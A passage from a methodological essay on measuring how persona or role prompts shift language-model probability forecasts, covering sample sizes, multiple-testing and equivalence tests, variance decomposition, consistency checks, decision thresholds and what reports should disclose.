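
Kaplan's method also includes a null test, which compares two samples from an unchanged model. A forecasting team that has run every prompt twice can do this without any more runs by treating the second baseline run as if it were a role. The true effect is zero, so if the analysis often shows a significant difference between baseline runs, its error estimates must be too small.

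### How many questions

The required number of independent pairs depends on the paired standard deviation s and the smallest change in the Brier score that the study should detect, δ:

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × s / δ)²

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning it would detect a true effect of size δ four times out of five.

With a standard deviation of 0.114, detecting a change of 0.01 takes about 1,020 independent pairs, so a study with 1,000 questions is about the right size. Detecting a change of 0.005 takes about 4,080 pairs, because halving the effect quadruples the required sample. The comparison of the short superforecaster persona with the control had 80% power only for changes of at least 0.016, even if all 389 pairs were independent.

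Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate somewhat larger samples of 1,392 predictions for a difference of 0.01 and 5,567 for 0.005. They assume that the two forecasts typically differ by 15 points, which makes the paired differences noisier. But they use a one-sided test, which can detect only improvement and needs about 21% fewer questions than a two-sided test. A two-sided test is better for role prompts because a role could make forecasts worse.

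Collecting several answers to each question can reduce the number of questions a test needs. Wang separates the noise that comes from a model answering the same question differently each time from the noise that comes from the choice of questions. Averaging repeated answers reduces only the first kind. In Wang's example of a programming test with 164 problems, pairing cuts the standard error of the difference between two models from 6 to 4 percentage points, and adding averaging cuts it to between 1 and 2.

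The size of this reduction is unknown for forecasts. If half of the paired variance came from wording and run-to-run noise, six answers per condition would reduce the number of questions needed to detect an effect of 0.01 from 1,020 to about 600. More repeats could not reduce it below 510. To measure the accuracy a user gets from a single answer, researchers should score each forecast and then average the scores. Averaging the forecasts first would measure the accuracy of the averaged forecast instead.

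A study of forecast shifts needs far fewer questions than a study of accuracy, because chance in how the questions resolve doesn't affect the shifts. If shifts have a standard deviation of 12 points, about 126 questions are enough to detect an average shift of 3 points towards bad news.

The figure of 0.114 comes from older models that had no news or web search and gave one answer per prompt. A pilot with the team's own model and prompts will give a better estimate of the shifts. The team can then use the formula for the variance of D to calculate the standard deviation of D from those shifts before any question resolves.

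### Testing many personas

If a team runs independent tests on 20 personas that have no effect, each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. A Bonferroni correction limits this chance to at most 5% by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, so each persona would need a p-value below 0.0025. Detecting an effect of 0.01 would then take about 1,940 questions instead of 1,020.

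The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It allows some false positives but limits their expected share of the significant results, usually to 5%. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies each one by the number of tests divided by its rank. If an adjusted value is larger than any that come after it, the procedure lowers it to the smallest of those later values.

Schoenegger and colleagues seem to have applied this procedure twice in their main analysis. Their prompt about 100 similar cases had a z-score of −2.563, which gives an uncorrected p-value of 0.010. It ranked third among 37 prompts, so the corrected value should be 0.010 × 37/3, or about 0.128. The paper lists 0.128 as the value before correction and 0.774 as the value after. The other prompts show the same pattern. Correcting only once would not make any more prompts significant, but five more prompts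 had p-values below 0.05 before correction, so the uncorrected results were less consistently null than the paper implies.

If the team preregisters a single comparison, such as the matched expert against the neutral text, and treats the other personas as exploratory, it does not need to correct for multiple comparisons.

### Showing that an effect is too small to matter

A high p-value doesn't show that a role has no effect. A study of 20 questions would give a high p-value for almost any role, because its confidence interval would be wide enough to include large benefits and large harms.

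In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that the effect is at least as large as a margin the team sets beforehand, such as a change of 0.005 in the Brier score in either direction. The team runs two one-sided tests, one to reject an improvement at least as large as the margin and the other to reject an equally large deterioration. If both tests reject at the 5% level, the data indicate that any effect is smaller than the margin. This happens when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin.

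By this standard, an interval from −0.004 to +0.002 would show that the role makes no meaningful difference. The short superforecaster persona would fail the test, even with a margin of 0.01, because its 90% interval runs from about −0.016 to +0.004 without adjusting for clustering.

The next table shows how many independent questions each kind of test needs for 80% power if the paired standard deviation is 0.114. The equivalence column assumes that the true effect is zero.

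| Effect or margin | Detect an effect, one persona | Detect an effect, 20 personas with Bonferroni | Show equivalence, one persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 260 | 490 | 280 |
| 0.01 | 1,020 | 1,940 | 1,110 |
| 0.005 | 4,080 | 7,770 | 4,450 |

The team has to set the margin before it sees the results, or it could choose one just wide enough to pass. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) tested whether AI systems recommend different remedies for financial complaints when only the complainant's writing style changes. In one comparison, Priest detected no reduction in disparity between groups, but had set no margin in advance and so did not conclude that the disparity was unchanged. Priest chose the margins for other comparisons after seeing the results, and therefore treats them only as rough benchmarks.

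An effect can be statistically significant but too small to matter. GPT-4o-mini recommended money 0.47 percentage points more often for complaints written in a college-educated style than for the same complaints written in a high-school style. The 95% interval, from 0.08 to 0.83, excludes zero but is entirely below Priest's benchmark of 1 point.

A small average effect can also hide larger effects on individual cases. In the same study, GPT-4o-mini made different decisions about money for two versions of the same complaint 3.8% of the time, and GPT-5-mini did so 6.3% of the time. Likewise, an equivalence test on a role's average effect doesn't show that individual forecasts stay the same.

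### Separating personas from wording and noise

To find out how much of the spread between forecasts comes from personas, researchers can split each forecast into parts:

forecast = question + persona + question-by-persona + wording + run

The question term reflects how likely the event is. The persona term is a persona's tendency to forecast higher or lower on every question. The question-by-persona term covers persona effects that depend on the question, such as a short seller persona shifting forecasts in opposite directions for good and bad news. The wording term is the effect of a particular paraphrase, and the run term is run-to-run noise. If these terms are independent, their variances add.

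Suppose that, on a single question, forecasts vary with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points across personas, 3 across wordings and 4 across runs. The 2 points include both persona terms, because they can't be separated using one question. With one call per persona, the variance of the forecasts is 4 + 9 + 16 = 29, so their standard deviation is √29, or about 5.4 points. Wordings and runs account for 25/29, or 86%, of that variance.

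With three wordings and five runs of each, the variance of the persona averages is 4 + 9/3 + 16/15 = 8.07, so their spread falls to 2.8 points. The table compares this with other ways to collect the answers.

| Answers per persona | Spread across personas | Share of variance due to personas |
|---|---|---|
| 1 wording, 1 run | 5.4 points | 14% |
| 1 wording, 15 runs | 3.8 points | 28% |
| 3 wordings, 2 runs each | 3.1 points | 41% |
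| 3 wordings, 5 runs each | 2.8 points | 50% |
| 15 wordings, 1 run each | 2.4 points | 71% |

Even with 15 answers per persona, the raw spread is larger than the true 2 points, so researchers should subtract the part due to wording and run-to-run variation. In the design with three wordings and five runs, repeated answers to one prompt give the run variance, about 16. The averages for different wordings of one persona should have a variance of 9 + 16/5 = 12.2, so subtracting 3.2 leaves the wording variance, 9. Subtracting a third of 12.2 from 8.07, the variance of the persona averages, leaves the persona variance, 4. One question gives only rough estimates, but averaging them over hundreds of questions makes them useful. If personas have no effect, some estimates will be negative by chance, and setting those to zero before averaging would create a false effect.

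*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) applies the same approach to simulated ratings of learners' written English. Kishore measures reliability on a scale where 1 means the scores contain no error. With one prompt and one model, five runs instead of one raised reliability from 0.74 to 0.78. Four runs spread over two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88. Repeated runs of one setup agreed very closely, with a typical agreement score of 0.93, because they shared the errors of that prompt and model.

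Variances are hard to estimate from a few examples. Kishore used only three models and estimated the variance between their average ratings at 0.08, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 4.14. Kishore therefore recommends six to ten paraphrases. Three wordings per persona still help to average out wording effects, but if each wording shifts the forecasts for all questions in the same direction, they give only a rough estimate of how large those effects are.

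The number of personas also affects how far the results generalise. A study with three personas can estimate how the short seller's forecasts differ from the labour economist's, but it provides little evidence about how much forecasts vary across professional roles in general.

Wording effects that apply to every question can also make a large study look more precise than it is. Suppose each wording of a persona shifts all forecasts by its own amount, with a standard deviation of 1 point across wordings, and shifts on individual questions vary around that amount with a standard deviation of 12 points. With 1,000 questions and one wording, the usual formula gives a standard error of 12/√1,000, or 0.38 points, for the average shift. The correct figure is about 1.07, and adding questions could never bring it below 1. Using six wordings would reduce it to about 0.56.

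In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found errors of this size in real evaluations. In tests of safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than corrected ones. In the safety test, the choice of models that judged the answers accounted for 44% of the variance in the estimated average, and wording accounted for less than 0.5%. Messing recommends running a small pilot to find the main source of error before the full study.

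### Why published persona shares range from 2% to 92%

Several studies report what share of the variance in a model's answers comes from personas, but their results differ widely because they measure different things.

| Study | Persona | Outcome | Persona's share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priest | Writing style of the person complaining | Probability of a monetary remedy | 1.6% |
| Fu and colleagues | Political persona assigned to the model | Left–right stance of the answer | About 11% to 25% |
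| Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues | Level of ADHD assigned to the model | ADHD score | 90% to 92% |

Priest's study varied the user's persona and kept the model's role the same. Two other models rewrote each complaint in 36 styles that combined age, location, education and social status, with instructions to keep every fact. A good decision system should ignore these styles, so a designer would hope their share is small.

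The 1.6% includes only persona effects that appeared in both models' rewrites. Which model wrote the rewrite accounted for 47% of the variance for each complaint, and the order of the answer options and run-to-run noise together accounted for 12%. The remaining 39% or so was mostly paraphrase, but it could include persona effects that appeared with only one of the rewriting models.

In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave five models a left-wing, centrist or right-wing persona and asked them to comment on policy news. Other models then scored each answer from −10 (left) to +10 (right). Personas explained 24.9% of the variance in scores for DeepSeek-V3.1 and about 21% for Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, but only about 11% for o4-mini and Mistral Small. The personas differed in political leaning, which is what the study measured, so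 they naturally had more effect than a complainant's grammar. Differences between news items made up most of the remaining variance, and without them the personas' share would have been higher.

*Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) scored models on the same trait that their prompts assigned. Seven models played people with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms, or had no persona, and then filled in an ADHD questionnaire. Each model also wrote about a working day in character, and three of the seven rated the same symptoms in those accounts. Personas explained 92.3% of the variance in the questionnaires and 89.5% in the ratings, while prompt wording explained less than 1%. These figures show that the models followed instructions, but they don't imply that economist personas would explain 90% of the variance in inflation forecasts.

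The share also depends on which personas are included. Average questionnaire scores, out of 36, were 1.2 for the low persona, 18.5 for the moderate one and 29.0 for the high one. With only the moderate and high personas, the published averages and standard deviations imply a share of roughly 70%.

The share of variance that prompts explain can differ widely between measures in the same experiment. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) reports that prompts explained 36% of the variance in the originality of models' answers, but only 4% in their fluency.

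In forecasting studies, shares of variance also depend heavily on whether the total includes differences between questions, because some events are much more likely than others. In the example with standard deviations of 2, 3 and 4 points, personas account for 14% of the variance between single answers to one question. If the questions' own probabilities vary with a standard deviation of 25 points, the same personas account for only 0.6% of the variance across the whole data set. Standard deviations in percentage points avoid this ambiguity, so researchers should report them alongside any shares.

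### Bias, information and noise

A change in the Brier score doesn't show why accuracy changed. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) presents a model that attributes the difference between two sets of forecasts to three causes. Bias is a systematic tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low. Information is variation in the forecasts that tracks what happens. Noise is variation unrelated to the outcomes.

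In this model, noise includes more than run-to-run noise. A persona that gave the same arbitrary answer to a question every time would have no run-to-run noise, but the arbitrary part of its forecasts would still count as noise.

The model assumes that a hidden, normally distributed quantity determines whether each event happens. It uses the forecasts and outcomes to estimate the bias, information and noise in each condition, and then how much each of these three contributes to the difference in expected Brier score between conditions.

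The cause of an improvement from a role prompt matters more than its size. If an economist persona improves the score by reducing bias, a fixed adjustment to the baseline forecasts might work just as well. If it reduces noise, averaging several baseline answers might do so too. Only a gain in information would suggest that the role helps the model use its knowledge or evidence better, which is what people usually hope an expert persona will do.

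Turtel and colleagues applied the model to versions of gpt-oss-120b that they had trained as forecasters on different scoring rules. The versions trained on the Brier score and on a logarithmic score had nearly identical Brier scores (0.1648 and 0.1653), but the first had gained more information and the second had reduced noise more. They suggest that a noisy forecaster with little bias may suit users who can average repeated forecasts, and a less noisy one may suit users who act on a single answer. They did not test personas.

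Satopää and colleagues developed the model with data from human forecasting tournaments, in which organisers had tried training forecasters, putting them in teams and selecting talented ones. Noise reduction played a surprisingly consistent part in all three. Their follow-up, *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (2021), reports that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. So if a panel of personas beats a single answer, it probably does so by reducing noise, unless the analysis shows a gain in information.

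The three contributions are estimates that depend on the model's assumptions. In Turtel and colleagues' study, their sum differed from the observed improvement by roughly 1% to 2% of the original model's Brier score. For two of the five trained versions, the breakdown also depended noticeably on whether the analysis used all five forecasts per question, their median or just one. If a role changed the Brier score by 0.002, that change would be too small to break down reliably, because an error of 1% to 2% of a typical score is already that large.

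## What spread across personas says about trust in a forecast

Someone with several persona forecasts for one question usually has to act before the outcome is known. Close agreement doesn't show whether the forecasts are right, because the personas may share a mistake. When the forecasts are far apart, asking each persona the question several times can show whether the gap is a real effect of the roles or run-to-run noise.

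### When personas agree

The survey simulation by Iadisernia and Camassa shows that agreement among forecasters can reveal little about their accuracy. In the table, spread is the standard deviation across forecasters in a typical round, and error is the average error of the median forecast in rounds up to 2023. All figures are in percentage points.

| Forecast | Spread, personas | Error, personas | Spread, humans | Error, humans |
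|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment, current year | 0.047 | 0.20 | 0.194 | 0.10 |
| Unemployment, next year | 0.046 | 0.47 | 0.296 | 0.42 |
| Unemployment, long term | 0.024 | 1.00 | 0.582 | 1.00 |
| Inflation, current year | 0.030 | 0.20 | 0.164 | 0.19 |
| Inflation, next year | 0.041 | 0.95 | 0.243 | 1.00 |
| Inflation, long term | 0.009 | 0.75 | 0.210 | 0.74 |

Between the current year and the long term, the personas' error for unemployment grew fivefold, while their spread halved. The human panel's spread tripled. Anyone who treated agreement among the personas as a sign of confidence would therefore have put the most trust in their least accurate unemployment forecasts.

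Errors from the training or prompt data that the personas share appear in every answer, so they don't widen the spread. In the earlier example, the standard deviation was 9 points for the model's own error, 2 for persona or wording effects and 4 for run-to-run noise. Five persona answers would have a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. Someone who treated them as five independent experts would calculate a standard error of 2 points for their average, but its typical error is about 9.2 points.

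Agreement across personas shows that the forecast hardly depends on which of the tested roles the prompt assigns. Any further confidence has to come from the model's record on similar questions.

Agreement after discussion is even weaker evidence. In Lorenz and Fritz's simulated panels, the panellists revised their estimates after seeing a summary of one another's answers and arguments, so they could converge without any new evidence about the question. The first-round spread is therefore more useful.

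Asking each persona for a range doesn't solve the problem either. In Lorenz and Fritz's benchmark tests, the personas' ranges contained the true success rate in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

### When personas disagree

Suppose repeated answers to an identical prompt have a standard deviation of 4 points. Five personas that answer once each will then differ by about 9 points from lowest to highest, on average, even if the roles have no effect. The gap will exceed 15 points about one time in 20. If each persona's forecast is instead the average of five answers, the expected gap falls to about 4 points, and it will exceed 7 only about one time in 20. Noise could therefore easily explain a 9-point gap between single answers. It probably doesn't explain a 9-point gap between the averages, though that gap could still come from the wording of the prompts rather than the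 roles.

When the spread across personas is no larger than noise, a user can treat their forecasts as repeated answers and average them. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) found that averaging repeated answers without personas improved accuracy. Averaging ten answers from Qwen3-32B gave a Brier score of 0.143, compared with 0.158 for one answer at temperature 0. For Claude Sonnet 4, averaging three answers improved the score from 0.146 to 0.143.

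Run-to-run noise can be noticeable even when it makes up a small share of the variance. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) collected three forecasts for each of 6,075 survey responses, and differences between repeated calls accounted for only about 4% of the variance. If all the forecasts together had a standard deviation of 10 points, the run-to-run standard deviation would be about 2 points.

If personas disagree by more than noise would explain, the forecast depends on how the prompt frames the question. The disagreement doesn't show which persona is right. A user can keep the baseline forecast as a default, treat the range across personas as a minimum for the uncertainty, and look for the fact or assumption that makes the personas' forecasts differ.

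Such disagreement may also be a sign that the subject is less familiar to the model. In the company-filings audit by Asaad and colleagues, user profiles shifted the evidence score two to four times as much for the smaller companies as for the largest. They suggest that models rely more on the prompt's framing when a document is less standardised or its subject less familiar.

### Testing whether spread predicts error

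Spread across personas would be a useful warning if forecasts with more of it turned out to be less accurate. Testing this requires resolved questions and some care, because spread and error both tend to be larger for forecasts near 50%, even if spread adds no information beyond the forecast itself. A calibrated forecast of p has an expected squared error of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and 0.09 at 10%. Spread tends to be smaller near 0% or 100% because forecasts there have less room to differ.

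A fairer test subtracts the expected error first. With p̄ for the average of the persona forecasts and o for the outcome, calculate for each question

excess error = (p̄ − o)² − p̄(1 − p̄)

and check whether it rises with spread. If the true probability is q, the excess averages (1 − 2p̄)(q − p̄). A forecast of 80% for an event with a true probability of 70% has an average excess of 0.06. Positive values mean that forecasts are too extreme, so if the excess rises with spread, users should move high-spread forecasts towards 50%. The test can't detect mistakes in forecasts of exactly 50%, because their squared error is 0.25 whatever happens.

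The test also needs many questions. If squared errors have a standard deviation of 0.15, as in the 38-prompt experiment, detecting a difference of 0.02 in mean squared error between the high-spread and low-spread halves takes about 880 questions per half.

No published study appears to have run this test on persona forecasts of yes-or-no events. The closest, *When AI Advisors Agree* (Ramdowar, 2026), analysed archived forecasts from an investment research platform that Ramdowar's company develops. Gemini models had forecast price changes over roughly three months for 232 assets, mostly shares, using seven "frameworks" with labels such as Michael Burry, Ray Dalio and Sherlock Holmes. Four batches of forecasts gave 928 outcomes.

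The average error rose with disagreement among the frameworks, from 10.31 percentage points in the quarter of cases with the least disagreement to 21.05 in the quarter with the most. Predicting no price change produced almost the same pattern, with errors of 9.89 and 21.15, because the frameworks disagreed more about volatile assets, whose prices are harder for anyone to forecast. Past volatility predicted error better than disagreement did overall, although almost all of its advantage came from one batch.

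The frameworks' average forecasts had a median size of only 3.16 points, so their errors could rarely differ much from those of a no-change forecast. This made any link between agreement and skill hard to detect. The four batches also covered overlapping periods.

Ramdowar also found that the apparent benefit of agreement about direction came from how the forecasts were combined. When at least six of the seven frameworks agreed on whether a price would rise, fall or stay flat, the direction of their average forecast was right 53% of the time, compared with 44% when fewer agreed. When the majority's direction was used as the forecast instead, the figures were 53% and 54%. The results differed because one or two large forecasts can pull an average to the opposite side from the majority, and this happened only when agreement was low.

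The variance between a model's repeated answers looks more promising as a sign of how far to trust a forecast. On 1,614 resolved questions, Dai and colleagues found that Brier scores generally got worse as this variance increased, although it was less informative among the most uncertain forecasts. The model's stated confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. Dai and colleagues did not adjust for how close each forecast was to 50%, which could explain part of the relationship between variance and accuracy.

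Disagreement between models has not been a reliable warning either. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven models scored the same company earnings calls, and their disagreement didn't significantly predict the error in analysts' later forecasts or any of four measures of disagreement among analysts and investors. In *ForecastGym* (2026), models disagreed more when forecasting at least a week before an event than in the last days before it, but the Brier score of their average forecast barely changed. The comparison included few of the earliest forecasts, so their scores are noisy.

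### Checking forecasts against each other

Some errors are visible before any outcome is known. If a model gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same election, at least one forecast must be too high. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) turned ten rules of probability into tests of this kind.

They measure an inconsistency by the profit that a bettor could guarantee by trading against the forecasts. If a model gives probability f to an event and g to its opposite, the guaranteed profit is

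−2 ln(√(f(1 − g)) + √((1 − f)g))

The profit is zero when f and g add up to 100%. It is about 0.01 for forecasts of 50% and 60%, and the researchers chose that as the threshold for failing a check so that small random differences don't count. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss 100% by 10 points, but the profit is about 0.057 because the same gap matters more near 0% or 100%. OpenAI's o1-mini failed this check on 58% of the questions taken from forecasting platforms. It failed on 56% when the two questions were paraphrases and should have had equal probabilities.

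Some consistency checks were much better than others at identifying inaccurate forecasters. The best one uses the rule that P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B). Across the models and prompts that Paleka and colleagues tested, violations of this rule had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score on one set of questions and 0.71 on another. For the check that the probabilities of an event and its opposite sum to 1, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. A model that answers 50% to everything passes this check but fails the conditional one, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. The sample of forecasters was small, and stronger models may simply be both more consistent and more accurate.

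A team could run the same consistency checks on each persona. A persona that fails has given probabilities that can't all be right, which is a reason to distrust it. Passing proves much less, since a short seller persona's forecasts can be consistent with each other and still too pessimistic. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to make them more consistent, accuracy did not reliably improve.

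Averaging forecasts across personas can produce inconsistent probabilities even when each persona's own forecasts are consistent. Suppose one persona gives 20% for A, 20% for B given A, and 4% for A and B together, while another gives 80%, 80% and 64%. The averages are 50%, 50% and 34%, but the first two imply 25% for A and B together.

### When a few points change a decision

A 5-point shift in a forecast matters only if it changes the decision. Suppose a manufacturer can pay $60,000 for a backup supplier, which would prevent a loss of $200,000 if its usual supplier goes on strike. Paying is worthwhile if the probability of a strike is above 30%. A baseline forecast of 28% implies an expected loss of $56,000, so the firm should not pay. A risk manager persona's forecast of 33% implies an expected loss of $66,000, so the firm should pay. If the two forecasts were 10% and 15%, the firm should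 not pay in either case.

Near the threshold, the wrong choice also costs fairly little on average. If the true probability is 33% and the firm doesn't pay for the backup, its expected loss is $6,000 more than the cost of the backup. If the true probability is 60% and every persona's forecast is 28%, the same choice makes the expected loss $60,000 more than that cost. An error shared by every persona can therefore cost the firm more than a disagreement that reverses the decision.

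Averaging doesn't necessarily make decisions stable. In the complaints study by Priest, averaging results from three standardised rewrites of each complaint reduced the variation in scores by about a fifth. But the chance that two versions of a complaint would lead to different decisions about money fell by less than 1 percentage point.

Small shifts can also add up when a conclusion depends on several forecasts. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. That part has seven components, all of which must hold. If they are independent, 95% confidence that all seven hold requires about 99.3% confidence in each. A persona that lowered confidence in each by 5 percentage points would reduce confidence that all seven hold to about 66%.

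### Choosing a convenient persona

Spread also lets people choose the answer they want. If 20 personas' forecasts are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest will be about 5.6 points above the mean on average, and the lowest about 5.6 points below it. In the strike example, if the personas' mean is 25% and the threshold is 30%, a manager who wants to hire the backup supplier has about a 62% chance of finding at least one persona whose forecast is above the threshold.

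Repeated runs of a single prompt can also vary enough for someone to pick the forecast they want. If the answers have a standard deviation of 4 points, the highest of 20 will be about 7.5 points above the mean on average. The chosen forecast may come with a sensible explanation and a suitable job title, so a reader who sees only that forecast can't detect the selection. Choosing the persona and the number of runs in advance prevents this. Otherwise, whoever presents the forecast should show every persona and run they tried.

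### Keeping the arguments

Personas can still help find arguments and risks. In the company-filings audit by Asaad and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.1 analysed a 2021 quarterly report from the chipmaker AMD, whose revenue had grown by 93% in a year. When prompted to act as a short seller, it pointed to a possible write-down after AMD's merger with Xilinx and to restrictive debt. An investor can check both risks without accepting the short seller's score.

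Written explanations can also reveal a problem with the question. Lorenz and Fritz found that their ransomware question was ambiguous by reading the panellists' reasoning, and the average estimates alone would not have shown this.

Barrett and colleagues recommend a similar role for people who review safety cases. They say challengers, including some from outside the company, should have the explicit goal of finding flaws in the developer's reasoning. They found it hard to put credible numbers on confidence, but they argue that trying can still improve the safety case.

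None of this shows that the persona is necessary. A plain prompt that asks for the strongest reasons why a forecast might be too high could elicit the same risks, and the filings audit didn't include one. A persona's argument should change the forecast only if it contains a relevant fact or consideration that the baseline answer missed and that holds up when checked.

### What to disclose

Readers can judge a persona forecast only if they know what the model would have answered without the persona and how much its answers vary even when the persona doesn't change. Published forecasting research often omits such basic details. Xu and colleagues cite a pilot audit of 12 benchmark papers that found substantial gaps, including missing descriptions of the software around the models.

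A report that uses personas should include the full prompt, the baseline forecast, the spread across all the personas tried, and the run-to-run noise. It also needs the model version and the number of runs, and the evidence if the model had any. For the strike example, the main figures could fit in a short note:

> The baseline forecast is 28%, the average of ten runs with a standard deviation of 4 points. The averages for all six personas tested, with ten runs each, ranged from 25% to 33%. Noise alone would produce a gap of about 3 points between the highest and lowest averages. The decision changes at a forecast of 30%. The full prompts and individual answers are attached.
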